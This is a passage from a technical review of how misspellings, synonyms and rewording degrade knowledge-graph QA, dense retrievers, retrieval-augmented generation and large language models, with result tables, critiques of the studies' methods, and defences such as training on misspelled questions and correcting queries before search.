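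On MetaQA, inserting an extra name hurt performance because the entity linker picked the longest matching name, which led it to the wrong entity. This drop almost disappeared once the system received the correct seed entity. The drop from relation paraphrases remained, since these affect how the neural network processes the question. A thorough rewording of the relation can therefore do more damage than an extra name.

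Ordinary users' questions cause both kinds of error. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025), which sorts a working service's failures by cause, lists "when the nexxt Tourde France" as a failure to recognise the relation and "Who won Paris" as a linking failure, because "Paris" could mean a tennis tournament or a cycle race. Even a strong linker can cause many of a system's errors. *KERAG* (2025), which pairs a language model with a knowledge graph, reports linking accuracy of 95.7% and overall accuracy of 90.8% on one collection. If every linking error led to a wrong answer, linking errors would account for nearly half of the failures.

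### Synonyms in systems that pair a language model with a graph

Earlier tests often did not include the knowledge graph. *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?* (2023) describes testing whether language models still answered knowledge-base questions correctly after random misspellings and paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) rewords questions from SimpleQuestions for a language model.

*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a combined system whose graph came from documents rather than a curated knowledge base. The system retrieves passages for a question, uses triples extracted from them to find related passages, and gives the result to a language model. The attack replaces up to five words with synonyms from a dictionary. It keeps a replacement only if the question stays similar by an automatic measure and the passages originally retrieved fall in the ranking.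 The attacker therefore needs to see the ranking, not just the answers.

Across three collections and three retrievers, the attack cut the average F1 from 30.8% to 19.8% with LLaMA3-8B and from 36.4% to about 19.7% with Qwen3-8B. An attacker who could also use the retriever's gradients lowered the averages to about 15%.

Tang and colleagues also compared two ways of using the graph on the HotpotQA collection. The synonyms lowered F1 from 50.1% to 35.3% with personalised PageRank, and from 54.2% to 37.5% with a method that groups closely connected entries. Both systems lost about 30% of their score, so PageRank was no more vulnerable than the other method. This result doesn't support Kumar and Mishra's claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because they used a different kind of graph and attack.

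With PageRank, the F1 for finding the supporting facts fell by 2.5 points, compared with 14.8 for the answers, so much of the loss probably occurred when the language model read the altered question. Five automatic synonyms can make a question hard for anyone to read, and no one checked them. Synonym programs can also damage names. *Investigating the use of Paraphrase Generation for Question Reformulation* (2022) reports "Neil Precious stone" as a paraphrase of Neil Diamond. Some of the lost F1 may therefore come from questions that a person would also get wrong.

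### Defences

Kumar and Mishra tried weighting the PageRank walk to favour relations similar to the question's words. With ELQ's seeds, the weighted walk scored 14.98% on restructured CWQ questions and the unweighted walk scored 15.38%, so the weighting does not explain the gain over 0.68%. It helped somewhat on WebQSP (22.33% against 17.69%).

The weighting can also lower accuracy, since it makes the subgraph depend on the relation words. With correct seeds, the system answered 37.24% of the CWQ questions with relation synonyms when the walk was unweighted, but only 9.86% when it was weighted. Correct seeds helped more reliably. They roughly doubled accuracy on restructured CWQ questions, to about 30% with or without weighting, so better linking looks more useful than weighting.

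Another defence gives the language model a predicted chain of relations, such as "director, place of birth", along with the neural network's candidate answers. On CWQ this raised accuracy from 45.62% to 51.43% for restructured questions and from 46.08% to 51.29% for relation synonyms, without any retraining. These scores cover only questions for which the neural network returned candidates, so they aren't comparable with its 0.68% accuracy in the full run. The network's accuracy on that subset was 24.19%. It answered only 24 restructured questions correctly in the full run, so the subset would contain about 99 questions if both figures came from the same run. The hints may also help just as much on unaltered questions.

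A different design may be more effective. EPR-KGQA looks up stored patterns of entities and relations in a single step. It answered about 59% of CWQ questions correctly when they were restructured or when their relation words were replaced with synonyms, which Kumar and Mishra describe as close to its normal accuracy. GMT-KBQA lost about 5 points or less from such changes but remained vulnerable to changed names.

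ExplaiGNN, a system for conversations, did much worse. Its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 9.8% with restructured questions and to 10.2% with relation synonyms. Kumar and Mishra think that an error in one turn causes errors in later turns. They altered every turn, so the result can't show whether changing one question would be enough to cause such a large drop.

A system can also avoid committing to one seed. *S-Path-RAG* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps several candidates for each name and gives less weight to paths through doubtful ones. For each entity on a path, it multiplies the path's weight by c to the power ρ, where c is the linker's confidence in the entity and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. If ρ is 1, an entity with a confidence of 0.5 halves the path's weight. The language model can also request clarification of a name, which prompts another search of the graph.

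The developers replaced 20% to 80% of the correct entities with likely wrong ones, and their system kept 92.1% of its usual F1, compared with 80.5% for an older system, RoG. On 1,000 questions reworded by GPT-4, the new system's F1 fell by 2.8%, compared with 6.1% for a system that uses ChatGPT to explore the graph. These tests come from the system's developers, and they don't isolate the effect of keeping several candidates.

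The relation words can also help to correct a name. Fu, Qiu and colleagues describe a method by Yu and colleagues that scores how well the relations around each candidate entity match the question, then uses the scores to choose an entity. If someone asks for the density of "golf" and the linker returns both golf and gold, the system can choose gold because only gold has a density. The method doesn't help with the Alien question, because Aliens also has a director with a birthplace.

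## Misspelled and reworded questions in document retrieval

DrQA finds articles by matching words. Many newer systems search by meaning instead, using lists of numbers (vectors) that a neural network computes for the question and for every passage. This should help with synonyms, but misspellings can still make retrieval much worse. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, tested a retriever of this kind on questions people had typed into Google. It placed a passage containing the answer among its top five results for 67% of the original questions, but for only 50% when the questions contained random misspellings.

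### How a dual encoder ranks passages

Their retriever is a dual encoder, which consists of two neural networks. One turns the question into a vector q, and the other turns each passage into a vector p of the same length. A passage's score is the dot product of the two:

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

The system can compute and store the passage vectors in advance. When a question arrives, it only has to compute one new vector and find the passages with the highest scores.

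Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how a misspelling can change the ranking. Suppose the vector for "What is the density of gold?" is (3, 1). A passage on gold's physical properties has the vector (2, 1), and a passage on gold jewellery has (1, 3). The first passage scores 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 and the second scores 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. If misspelling "density" moves the question's vector to (2, 2), the scores become 6 and 8, and the jewellery passage comes first. (These numbers are made up.)

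The networks learn their vectors from questions paired with passages that answer them. Training tries to minimise the loss

L = −log [ e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the score of the right passage and the sum covers the scores s⁻ of the wrong ones. In the example, the loss is 0.31 for the correct spelling and 2.13 for the misspelling. A retriever that trains only on correctly spelled questions never has to reduce the second figure.

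A misspelling moves the vector because both networks, which are versions of BERT, split unfamiliar words into pieces from their vocabulary. They split "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and "robustnessd" into the same two pieces plus "d", so an extra letter at the end has little effect. An error near the start or middle is more likely to produce pieces that also occur in unrelated words. A real-word error such as "destiny" may not be split, but it probably moves the vector towards questions about fate.

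### Which misspelled words did the most damage

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which contains Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They also tested on 6,980 questions from MS MARCO, which contains Bing searches and 8.8 million passages.

A program altered each word of a question with a probability of 20%. It inserted, deleted, swapped or substituted a random letter, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, or replaced the word with a common misspelling from a list. The average question in Natural Questions has about nine words, so the program typically changed one or two.

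The researchers then repeated the test twice, once misspelling only words other than stop words and once misspelling only phrases that the question shares with the right passage. In "Who was the president of the united states during wwi?", the shared phrase is "president of the united states". Most of these phrases are names. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions for which the top five passages contained the answer, for the original retriever and for three retrained versions.

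| Misspelled words | Original retriever | Trained on misspelled questions | Trained with a contrastive loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.31 | 66.45 | 66.31 | 67.47 |
| Random words | 49.52 | 60.69 | 55.51 | 62.13 |
| No stop words | 40.60 | 56.14 | 49.47 | 57.78 |
| Shared phrases only | 38.89 | 51.68 | 44.04 | 53.15 |

The original retriever lost 18 percentage points to random misspellings and 28 to misspellings in shared phrases. The chance of altering each eligible word was the same in both tests, so the larger loss isn't due to more misspellings. This comparison between keywords and random words, which the DPAEG and LIME experiments lacked, shows that the choice of word matters a great deal. However, finding the shared phrases requires the right passage, which someone testing a commercial assistant may not have.

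Misspelling a word also did more harm if the word was rare in the training questions. This helps explain the losses from misspelled names, since the names in the test questions often differ from those in training, while words like "who" and "was" appear in both.

The researchers measured a word's importance by its share of the question's total IDF. Deleting an unimportant misspelled word before searching worked almost as well as retraining. Deleting an important one was worse than leaving the misspelling in, even for the original retriever. Unlike DrQA's search, a dual encoder can evidently recover part of a misspelled word from its pieces.

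### Training retrievers on misspelled questions

The simplest remedy in the table is data augmentation. During training, a program chooses the correctly spelled or a misspelled version of each question with equal probability, and always pairs it with the same correct passage.

The contrastive loss applies the formula given earlier to the questions themselves, replacing the right passage with the misspelled version of the question and the wrong passages with other questions. Training therefore pulls a question and its misspelled version together and pushes different questions apart.

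Using both methods recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to random misspellings but only half of the accuracy lost to misspelled shared phrases. Data augmentation accounted for most of the improvement, and the contrastive loss added about 1.5 points. Neither method noticeably hurt accuracy on correctly spelled questions. But the same program produced the misspellings for training and testing, so the gains on real users' misspellings could be smaller.

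#### Alignment, robustness and contrast

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, included real misspellings in their tests. They set three aims for training:

- Alignment: a question's vector should be close to those of the passages that answer it.
- Robustness: a misspelled question should be close to its correct version.
- Contrast: questions that need different passages should be far apart, and so should passages that answer different questions.

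Some researchers argue that earlier methods neglected contrast. Contrast matters because a misspelling always moves a question's vector a little. If the neighbouring questions are far away, the misspelled question can still end up closest to its correct version.

Their method, dual self-teaching, makes 40 misspelled copies of each training question. The model turns the scores of the passages into probabilities, for the correct question and for each copy. Suppose the correct question gives two passages 80% and 20%, while a misspelled copy gives them 50% each. Training pushes the copy's probabilities towards 80% and 20%, so the model's own ranking for the correct question acts as the teacher. The method is "dual" because it does the same in the other direction, ranking questions for each passage. The total loss is

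L = (1 − β)L_CE + βL_KL

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, applied in both directions to correctly spelled questions. L_KL measures how much the probabilities for the misspelled copies differ from those for the correctly spelled question, and β sets the balance between the two losses.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on misspelled questions, as a percentage. A question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The real misspellings come from DL-typo, a set of 60 queries that users mistyped. CharacterBERT is a version of BERT that builds each word's representation from its letters instead of from word pieces.

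| Training | BERT, MS MARCO | BERT, real misspellings | CharacterBERT, MS MARCO | CharacterBERT, real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct questions only | 14.3 | 43.1 | 16.2 | 37.6 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 53.0 | 25.8 | 57.8 |
| Augmentation and contrastive loss | 23.4 | 53.6 | 26.3 | 63.5 |
| Self-teaching in one direction | 23.7 | 52.5 | 27.4 | 61.9 |
| Dual self-teaching | 26.0 | 55.8 | 28.8 | 74.2 |

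Dual self-teaching did best in every column, and all the methods helped with real misspellings. With BERT, its lead over the next best method was 2.2 points, but there were only 60 queries, so this is equivalent to moving the right passage from second to first place on about three of them. Its 10.7-point lead with CharacterBERT is statistically significant.

Contrast accounts for only part of the gain. On MS MARCO, one-way self-teaching with BERT scored 23.7 with one misspelled copy per question and 24.9 with 40. Adding the other direction raised the score to 26.0, so the extra copies and the extra direction contributed about equally. This is still below the 33.6 that the same BERT model scored on correctly spelled MS MARCO questions.

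#### Retrievers built from large language models

Many recent retrievers use a large language model in place of BERT. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested openly available ones with misspelled, reordered and reworded questions. They found that these retrievers were more robust to misspellings than BERT-type retrievers but still vulnerable to synonyms, which is surprising because the reason for using vectors was to match meanings instead of words. Paraphrases did more harm when the original questions were short, and larger models tended to be more robust in the one family they compared.

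### Separating search errors from answer errors

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested how a changed question affects each part. They made the following changes to questions such as "when does the cannes film festival take place":

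- Typos: a program replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in 10% or 25% of the words, leaving stop words alone ("takr place").
- Formal tone: "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?"
- Redundancy: the new version adds that the festival celebrates cinema and attracts film-makers from all over the world.
- Ambiguity: "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?"

GPT-4o wrote the last three kinds of change. Each question had five versions for each kind. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts from several passages) and BioASQ, a biomedical collection.

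The team tested two dense retrievers, BGE and Contriever, and two versions of BM25, a word-matching method similar to DrQA's. They combined these with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The table gives recall for BGE and the simpler version of BM25, which is the percentage of relevant passages that each ranked in its top five.

| Questions and retriever | Original | Formal | Redundant | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
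|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.82 | 69.34 | 66.92 | 64.45 | 62.94 | 47.75 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.81 | 54.20 | 44.72 | 49.38 | 54.34 | 41.92 |
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.59 | 61.65 | 55.10 | 51.60 | 50.04 | 34.35 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.87 | 32.80 | 23.64 | 23.55 | 25.87 | 17.12 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.06 | 34.82 | 33.01 | 30.24 | 30.43 | 27.83 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.22 | 37.89 | 25.01 | 33.37 | 35.94 | 29.87 |

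BM25 suffered much more than BGE from redundant text, which makes sense because every extra word can match irrelevant documents.

Perçin and colleagues also conclude that word-matching retrievers are more robust to typos, but their figures don't support this well. With 25% typos, BM25 lost a smaller share of its recall than BGE on HotpotQA (31% versus 34%), but a larger share on Natural Questions (52% versus 47%) and BioASQ (34% versus 23%). BM25's recall fell by fewer percentage points on Natural Questions mostly because it started lower.

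#### Testing the language model alone

To isolate the language model, the team ran it without any documents and then with only the correct ones. Typos lowered scores sharply when the model had to answer from memory. Providing the correct documents removed most of this loss, especially at the 10% typo level, probably because a model that can read the answer in a passage depends less on the wording of the question. Ambiguous questions lowered scores in both set-ups, as did redundant text in the biomedical questions.

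The team then ran the full system and calculated how closely changes in its answers followed changes in each part. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always moved together, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For BGE with Llama 3.1, some of the correlations were:

| Questions and change | With the retriever's score | With the model's score given correct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 25% typos | 0.40 | 0.03 |
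| Natural Questions, ambiguity | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| BioASQ, 25% typos | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| BioASQ, ambiguity | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| BioASQ, redundancy | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Typos seem to cause most of their harm during retrieval, while ambiguity and redundancy in biomedical questions affect the language model more. But all these correlations are weak. Even a correlation of 0.40 means that changes in retrieval account for only about 16% (0.40²) of the variation in the answers.

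In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether misspellings cause errors in the search or in the reading. They gave the language model the misspelled question with the documents retrieved with the correct one, and then the correct question with the documents retrieved with the misspelled one. Either swap improved the answers compared with using the misspelled question throughout, and using the correct question for both steps worked best. Misspellings therefore cause some errors in each step.

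### Unnatural wording and ambiguous wording

Perçin and colleagues found that scores fell on questions reworded by GPT-4o, even though the new wording was more predictable to a language model. The reworded questions had lower perplexity than the originals when measured with GPT-2-large, which Kumar and Mishra also used to measure perplexity. Perçin and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that reworded questions do badly just because they are odd English that a language model has rarely seen.

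This is a reasonable argument for the formal, redundant and ambiguous versions. It doesn't work for typos because they raised perplexity, so unfamiliar text could still explain those losses. Perplexity is also averaged over the whole text, and a long question gives the model more context for predicting its later words, so the redundant versions may have had low perplexity partly because they were longer.

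Evidence from human rewording points the other way. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had 12 annotators reword 600 questions without changing their meaning. The reworded questions were less predictable to language models than the originals, and the models answered them less accurately. The system's later searches tended to drift more for less predictable questions, but the correlation was only −0.15. Unnaturalness may therefore contribute to some failures without being the main cause.

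A more basic problem with the ambiguous versions is that they may have several correct answers, but the scoring accepts only the original one. GPT-4o was instructed to paraphrase each question while "making it unclear to answer", for example by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "rapper" with "artist". Several artists may have recorded songs with a given title, even if only one rapper did.

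Some of the ambiguous versions are harmless, like the one about Cannes, and a system that fails on those is over-sensitive. Others make the answer unclear and need clarification, so they are not adversarial questions. Because the study reports no human check to separate the two kinds, the drop in BGE's recall from 64.59% to 51.60% on ambiguous Natural Questions can't count as a measure of poor robustness. The typo and formal-tone results are better evidence about robustness.

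### Does searching make a system more fragile?

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) compared RAG systems with language models that answered from memory. They used two dense retrievers, nine language models and four collections of questions. GPT-4o-mini made the questions less formal, harder to read or more polite. Other programs added typos or translated the questions into Afrikaans and back.

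On PopQA, a collection of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the changes cut the accuracy of the RAG systems by an average of 22.53% of the original score, while the language models without retrieval lost 10.78%. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that retrieval errors carry over into the answer.

That is probably right, but the two set-ups succeed on different questions. A language model on its own is likely to know about famous subjects and miss obscure ones, and a famous name is easier to recognise when the question contains an error. A search can also find obscure subjects, but only if the name still matches. As with Siri and Zo, a fairer comparison would use only the questions that both had answered correctly.

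The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the type of change. With the ModernBERT retriever, accuracy on PopQA fell by 33.86% after translation into another language and back, 20.55% with typos and 8.64% with politer wording. Translation can damage names, though, as in one printed example where "HMS Blankney" became "HMS Blankey". Two annotators checked 250 altered questions and found that about 95% kept their answer, but the sample came from two of the other collections, so it doesn't cover the questions with the largest losses.

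An informal version of a question might begin with "Hey, do you happen to know" and end with "I'm kinda curious!", and these words can shift the question's vector. Informal wording had little effect on retrieval from some collections and a large effect on others. On MS MARCO, it cut Contriever's recall by 40%, from about 25% to 15%.

Larger language models helped only with some changes to the questions. On PopQA questions made harder to read, Qwen2.5's performance fell by 22.35% with 3 billion parameters and by 16.25% with 72 billion. After translation, it fell by about 33% at either size. A larger model can make better use of retrieved passages, but it can't use a passage that the retriever missed.

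Often the right passage is still in the list, but lower down. Typos cut Contriever's recall by 22% in the top five but only 12% in the top 100. Cao and colleagues therefore added a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the list. This raised recall by 16.56% for altered questions and 7.40% for the originals, which narrowed the gap between them but didn't close it.

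#### Systems that decide when to search

Adaptive RAG systems search only when the language model seems to need more information, and they may search several times. A changed question can therefore also change whether the system searches and what it searches for.

Jang and colleagues tested two such systems, each with two language models, on six collections. With the model QwQ-32B and BM25 search, one system answered 63.4% of the original questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA correctly, but only 50.6% after a program had added spelling errors. The attack therefore succeeded on at least 20% of the questions the system had first answered correctly. Switching to Contriever, a dense retriever, didn't solve the problem, as accuracy still fell from 59.2% to 45.8%.

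The spelling errors were severe. One question became "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri (1996 Film )?", which people can read only with some effort. The errors also made some models overconfident, so these models answered from memory when they needed to search.

The annotators' versions lowered accuracy by about as much, to 43.4% with Contriever, but some of them may have changed the answer. One original question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The annotator's version asked "Who was born first", which calls for a person, not a film. The system's first two searches were nearly the same for both versions. By the fourth, the system was looking for a Korean film in response to the reworded question and no longer found the right documents. Although this question isn't a fair test, it shows that an early difference in wording can grow over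 several searches.

### Correcting the question before the search

If misspellings harm both the search and the answer, correcting them first should improve both. Zhang and colleagues tested this in QE-RAG on six collections, using a BGE retriever and two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. A program corrupted 20% of the questions with spelling, keyboard and handwriting-recognition errors. The table gives the average F1.

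| Method | No questions corrupted | 20% of questions corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 41.84 | 38.04 |
| Language model corrects the question directly | 27.93 | 26.89 |
| Retriever trained on corrupted questions | 42.33 | 39.09 |
| That retriever, plus correction with retrieved documents | 42.33 | 40.16 |

Standard RAG's score fell by only 3.8 points overall because four-fifths of the questions were unchanged. If the corrupted questions were otherwise typical, their average score fell by about 19 points, or nearly half.

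Asking a language model to correct the question made retrieval much worse, even when the question had no errors. Zhang and colleagues blame overcorrection, in which the model replaces unusual but correct words with more common ones. This is an obvious risk for rare names, because a small model can treat an unfamiliar surname as a misspelling.

Their own method first searches with the question as typed, then gives the results to a language model they trained to correct questions. If someone asks about the "telesope" and the passages mention telescopes, the model has evidence for the right word. The passages can also confirm that an odd-looking name is real. The system then searches again with the corrected question. This reduced the estimated loss per corrupted question from about 19 points to 11, without lowering accuracy on uncorrupted questions.

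The method uses the specially trained retriever because it depends on the first search finding something relevant. As in the earlier experiments, the same program made the errors for training and testing. Zhang and colleagues also assume, without reporting a check, that the corrupted questions kept their meaning. The program chose each word with a probability of 30% and corrupted characters in it with the same probability. If the second probability applied to each letter, a chosen nine-letter word would typically have two or three wrong letters, and some questions would be hard for anyone to read.

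#### Rewriting more than the spelling

In HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches for real passages that resemble it. The imaginary passage may not repeat a misspelling in the question, but if the model misinterprets the question, the passage will be about the wrong thing.

Results with HyDE vary widely. In QE-RAG, HyDE reduced the average F1 on correctly spelled questions from 41.84 to 12.83. With Llama 3 on PopQA, F1 fell from 40.83 to 2.27. Even if the search failed, the language model could still use what it learned in training, so a score that low suggests another problem in the set-up, which may also have affected direct correction. Cao and colleagues found much smaller effects on PopQA, where HyDE raised ModernBERT's recall by 2.61% on most kinds of altered questions but lowered it by 5.43% on the originals and by 11% on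 the translated ones.

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) reports that HyDE generally improved retrieval on ordinary questions when GPT-4o wrote the passages. Results were best when the system could decide case by case whether to rewrite. A stronger model may explain part of the difference from QE-RAG's results, but these questions also had no added misspellings.

*chATLAS* (2026) describes a more cautious design in an assistant for the ATLAS particle-physics experiment. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, corrects the spelling of each question and replaces words such as "it" with whatever they refer to. The system then searches with the rewritten question. The developers also tried HyDE, which found more of the relevant documents but often introduced invented context, so they left it out.

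## Word changes in questions put to large language models

A large language model that answers from memory does not run a search that a misspelling could mislead, so its errors come from how it handles the question. The newest models covered here are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. In results published in 2026, misspelling about half the words in multiple-choice questions lowered Claude's score by 4.28 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.32. When GPT-5 had to write its own answers instead of choosing from options, awkward paraphrases made it fail on 6% to 10% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Both companies have since released newer models, and Shi and colleagues tested some of them, but they altered tables rather than questions.

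Scores on multiple-choice and free-answer questions should be considered separately. The options in a multiple-choice question include the correct answer, which can help a model interpret a garbled question, and the model can also pick the correct option by chance. Free-answer questions offer neither advantage.

### Misspelled multiple-choice questions

Researchers at Meta and two universities released *Brittlebench* in March 2026 and have since revised it. They tested eight models on six collections of multiple-choice questions (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA), using four groups of changes:

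- Word-level changes include misspellings, missing stop words, split or merged words and extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Additions include a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation of the question.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the grammar or both.

The table shows average accuracy on the unaltered questions and how many percentage points five of the models lost after some of these changes.

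| Model | Unaltered (%) | Misspellings | No stop words | Runs of spaces | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 4.28 | 4.56 | 6.49 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 8.34 | 4.50 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.05 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.99 | 5.49 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.32 | 6.15 | 9.42 | −2.73 (a gain) |

Misspellings reduce the accuracy of every model, including the largest. Judging by the drops in accuracy, the attack succeeded on at least 5.4% of the questions that Claude had originally answered correctly and at least 12.6% of those that GPT-5 had. The true rates are probably higher, because some wrong answers will have become right by chance, making the drops smaller.

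This is a severe test, since the program misspelled each word with a probability of 50%. It also picked the words at random, so the results don't show how much harm a single misspelled keyword would do. The questions mostly kept their answers. GPT-5, used as a judge, flagged only 5 of 2,400 sampled questions as damaged by word-level changes, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators 94% of the time. But both GPT-5 and the annotators saw the original next to the altered version, which would be harder to understand on its own.

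Removing stop words lowered Claude's performance slightly more than the misspellings did, so language models evidently use such words more than a knowledge-base system does. Some of the drop may be justified, though, because deleting "of" or "to" can make a question about quantities ambiguous.

#### Reasons for caution about the scores

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results understate what it can do. Even adding spaces around punctuation marks lowered its score by 3.68 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1. Personas, emotional appeals and all three kinds of paraphrase each lowered its score by 4 to 6 points. Perhaps 4 of the 9.32 points it lost to misspellings therefore had little to do with spelling. The researchers ran each version only once, and repeating the unaltered questions would have shown how much GPT-5's score varies from run to run.

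Another surprising result is that Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, beat both commercial models on the unaltered questions. One possible reason is that the scoring program accepts an answer only if the model puts its letter in a required place, so it can mark a correct answer wrong for bad formatting. In a separate analysis that left out unreadable answers, Claude scored 92.00% on unaltered questions and lost an average of 2.79 points to misspellings, missing stop words and runs of spaces, compared with 5.11 points in the main results. Formatting may not explain the whole difference, because the separate analysis weighted every question equally while the main results weighted every collection equally.

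Formatting probably also explains much of the study's best-known figure, a drop of about 21% in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when questions were put in quotation marks. Accuracy fell from 43.48% to 21.87%, and from 33.13% to 10.67% when the prompt also contained a few solved examples. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a readable letter, which is a real fault but a different one from misunderstanding a word.

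#### Reasoning before answering

The separate analysis also tested whether Claude was more robust when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. With reasoning, its accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 92.00% to 93.02%, and its average loss from word-level changes fell from 2.79 points to 2.38. The written reasoning was worse on the altered questions, as judged by GPT-5, which may be why it didn't help more.

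### Separating task difficulty from brittleness

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because the wording threw it off. *Brittlebench* separates the two by asking the same questions in many wordings and splitting the variance of the results:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, and P is the wording. The first term measures how much the average result varies between questions, which reflects difficulty. The second measures how much the result varies between wordings of the same question. A model's brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

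Suppose a model is asked two questions, each in four wordings. It gets the first right every time and the second right twice. Six of the eight answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The difficulty term is the variance between the two questions' average results, 1 and 0.5, which is 0.0625. The variance across wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or about 67%.

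Adding a third question that the model gets wrong in all four wordings changes the total variance to 0.25 and the wording term to 0.083, so the brittleness score falls to 33%. The model is no more consistent on the first two questions than before. A brittleness score therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the model, and it doesn't measure the share of answers that change.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. These are upper limits, since any random variation between runs counts as an effect of wording. A harsher set of changes would also raise every score.

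Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but for less on the other four collections. The researchers suggest that many models have now learned the material in MMLU and GPQA about equally well, so the models differ mainly in robustness. Guessing is another possible explanation, especially for GPQA, whose questions are written for graduate-level experts. If a model guesses blindly and its answer changes with the wording, nearly all the variance counts as brittleness. A free-answer test would reduce this problem because a blind guess is rarely right.

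A single kind of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two models with close scores is enough to count.

### When misspellings leave a score unchanged

In results from September 2026, Kodavali and Singh found several cases in which misspellings did no apparent harm. They tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from 2024 or earlier. They replaced, doubled or removed a letter in up to half the words of multiple-choice questions.

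On MMLU, accuracy fell as the number of misspellings rose. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, 10.6% with replaced letters and 8.85% with removed ones. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, the larger Phi-4 lost up to 9.79%. But Gemma 2 2B scored above its original level on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and Llama 3.2 1B and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B improved slightly on MuSR. On GPQA there was no clear trend for any kind of misspelling.

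Kodavali and Singh think that GPQA's questions are so difficult that spelling makes little difference. Small models may have few correct answers to lose. A model that scores 30% on questions with four options is only 5 points above guessing, so making every question unreadable would lower its score by only about 5 points. The small gains are probably noise. On MMLU, scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1 across different random misspellings, and scores on smaller collections should vary more.

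They attribute the losses of the two Phi models to training on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few typing errors. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Model size did not reliably predict robustness, but the study included no models above 14 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the much larger models behind commercial assistants are more robust.

Another test in the same study kept the question unchanged but replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the correct answer. Accuracy fell substantially on every collection except MuSR. The models often chose one of the wrong options, which resembles over-stability. The multiple-choice format partly causes this fault, since a model that writes its own answer doesn't have to choose between wrong ones.

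#### Changed answers behind an unchanged average

A model's average score can stay the same even when many of its answers change. *perturber* (Tran, October 2026) describes a software library that applies 68 kinds of change to a text, one at a time. The paper includes early results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there" or "to" and "too", hardly affected the average score of any model tested, but it changed about 50 of each model's answers.

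If the average stayed the same and every change was between right and wrong, about 25 correct answers became wrong and 25 wrong answers became right. The average alone would suggest that the swaps had no effect. A success rate based on the retained set would include the 25 correct answers that became wrong. Similar changes could have occurred in the flat results on GPQA.

The gains and losses cancel out, so the models probably gave two options almost equal probability, and the edit changed which one ranked higher. Misunderstanding of the questions is a less likely explanation, because it should mostly cause losses. Bad formatting can't explain the changes, because the model doesn't write anything in this test. A program picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability.

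Tran also presents twelve cases in which a small edit to the question, with the options unchanged, made a model switch from the correct option to a wrong one. The edits include a doubled space, a typing error and a swap of easily confused words. Some of the word swaps changed the answer without changing the number of tokens.

Tran chose these cases for their result, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Llama 3.3 70B judged that each edit had kept the meaning, but it isn't a very strict judge. In another of the paper's examples, it accepted a version of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

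### Free answers to reworded questions

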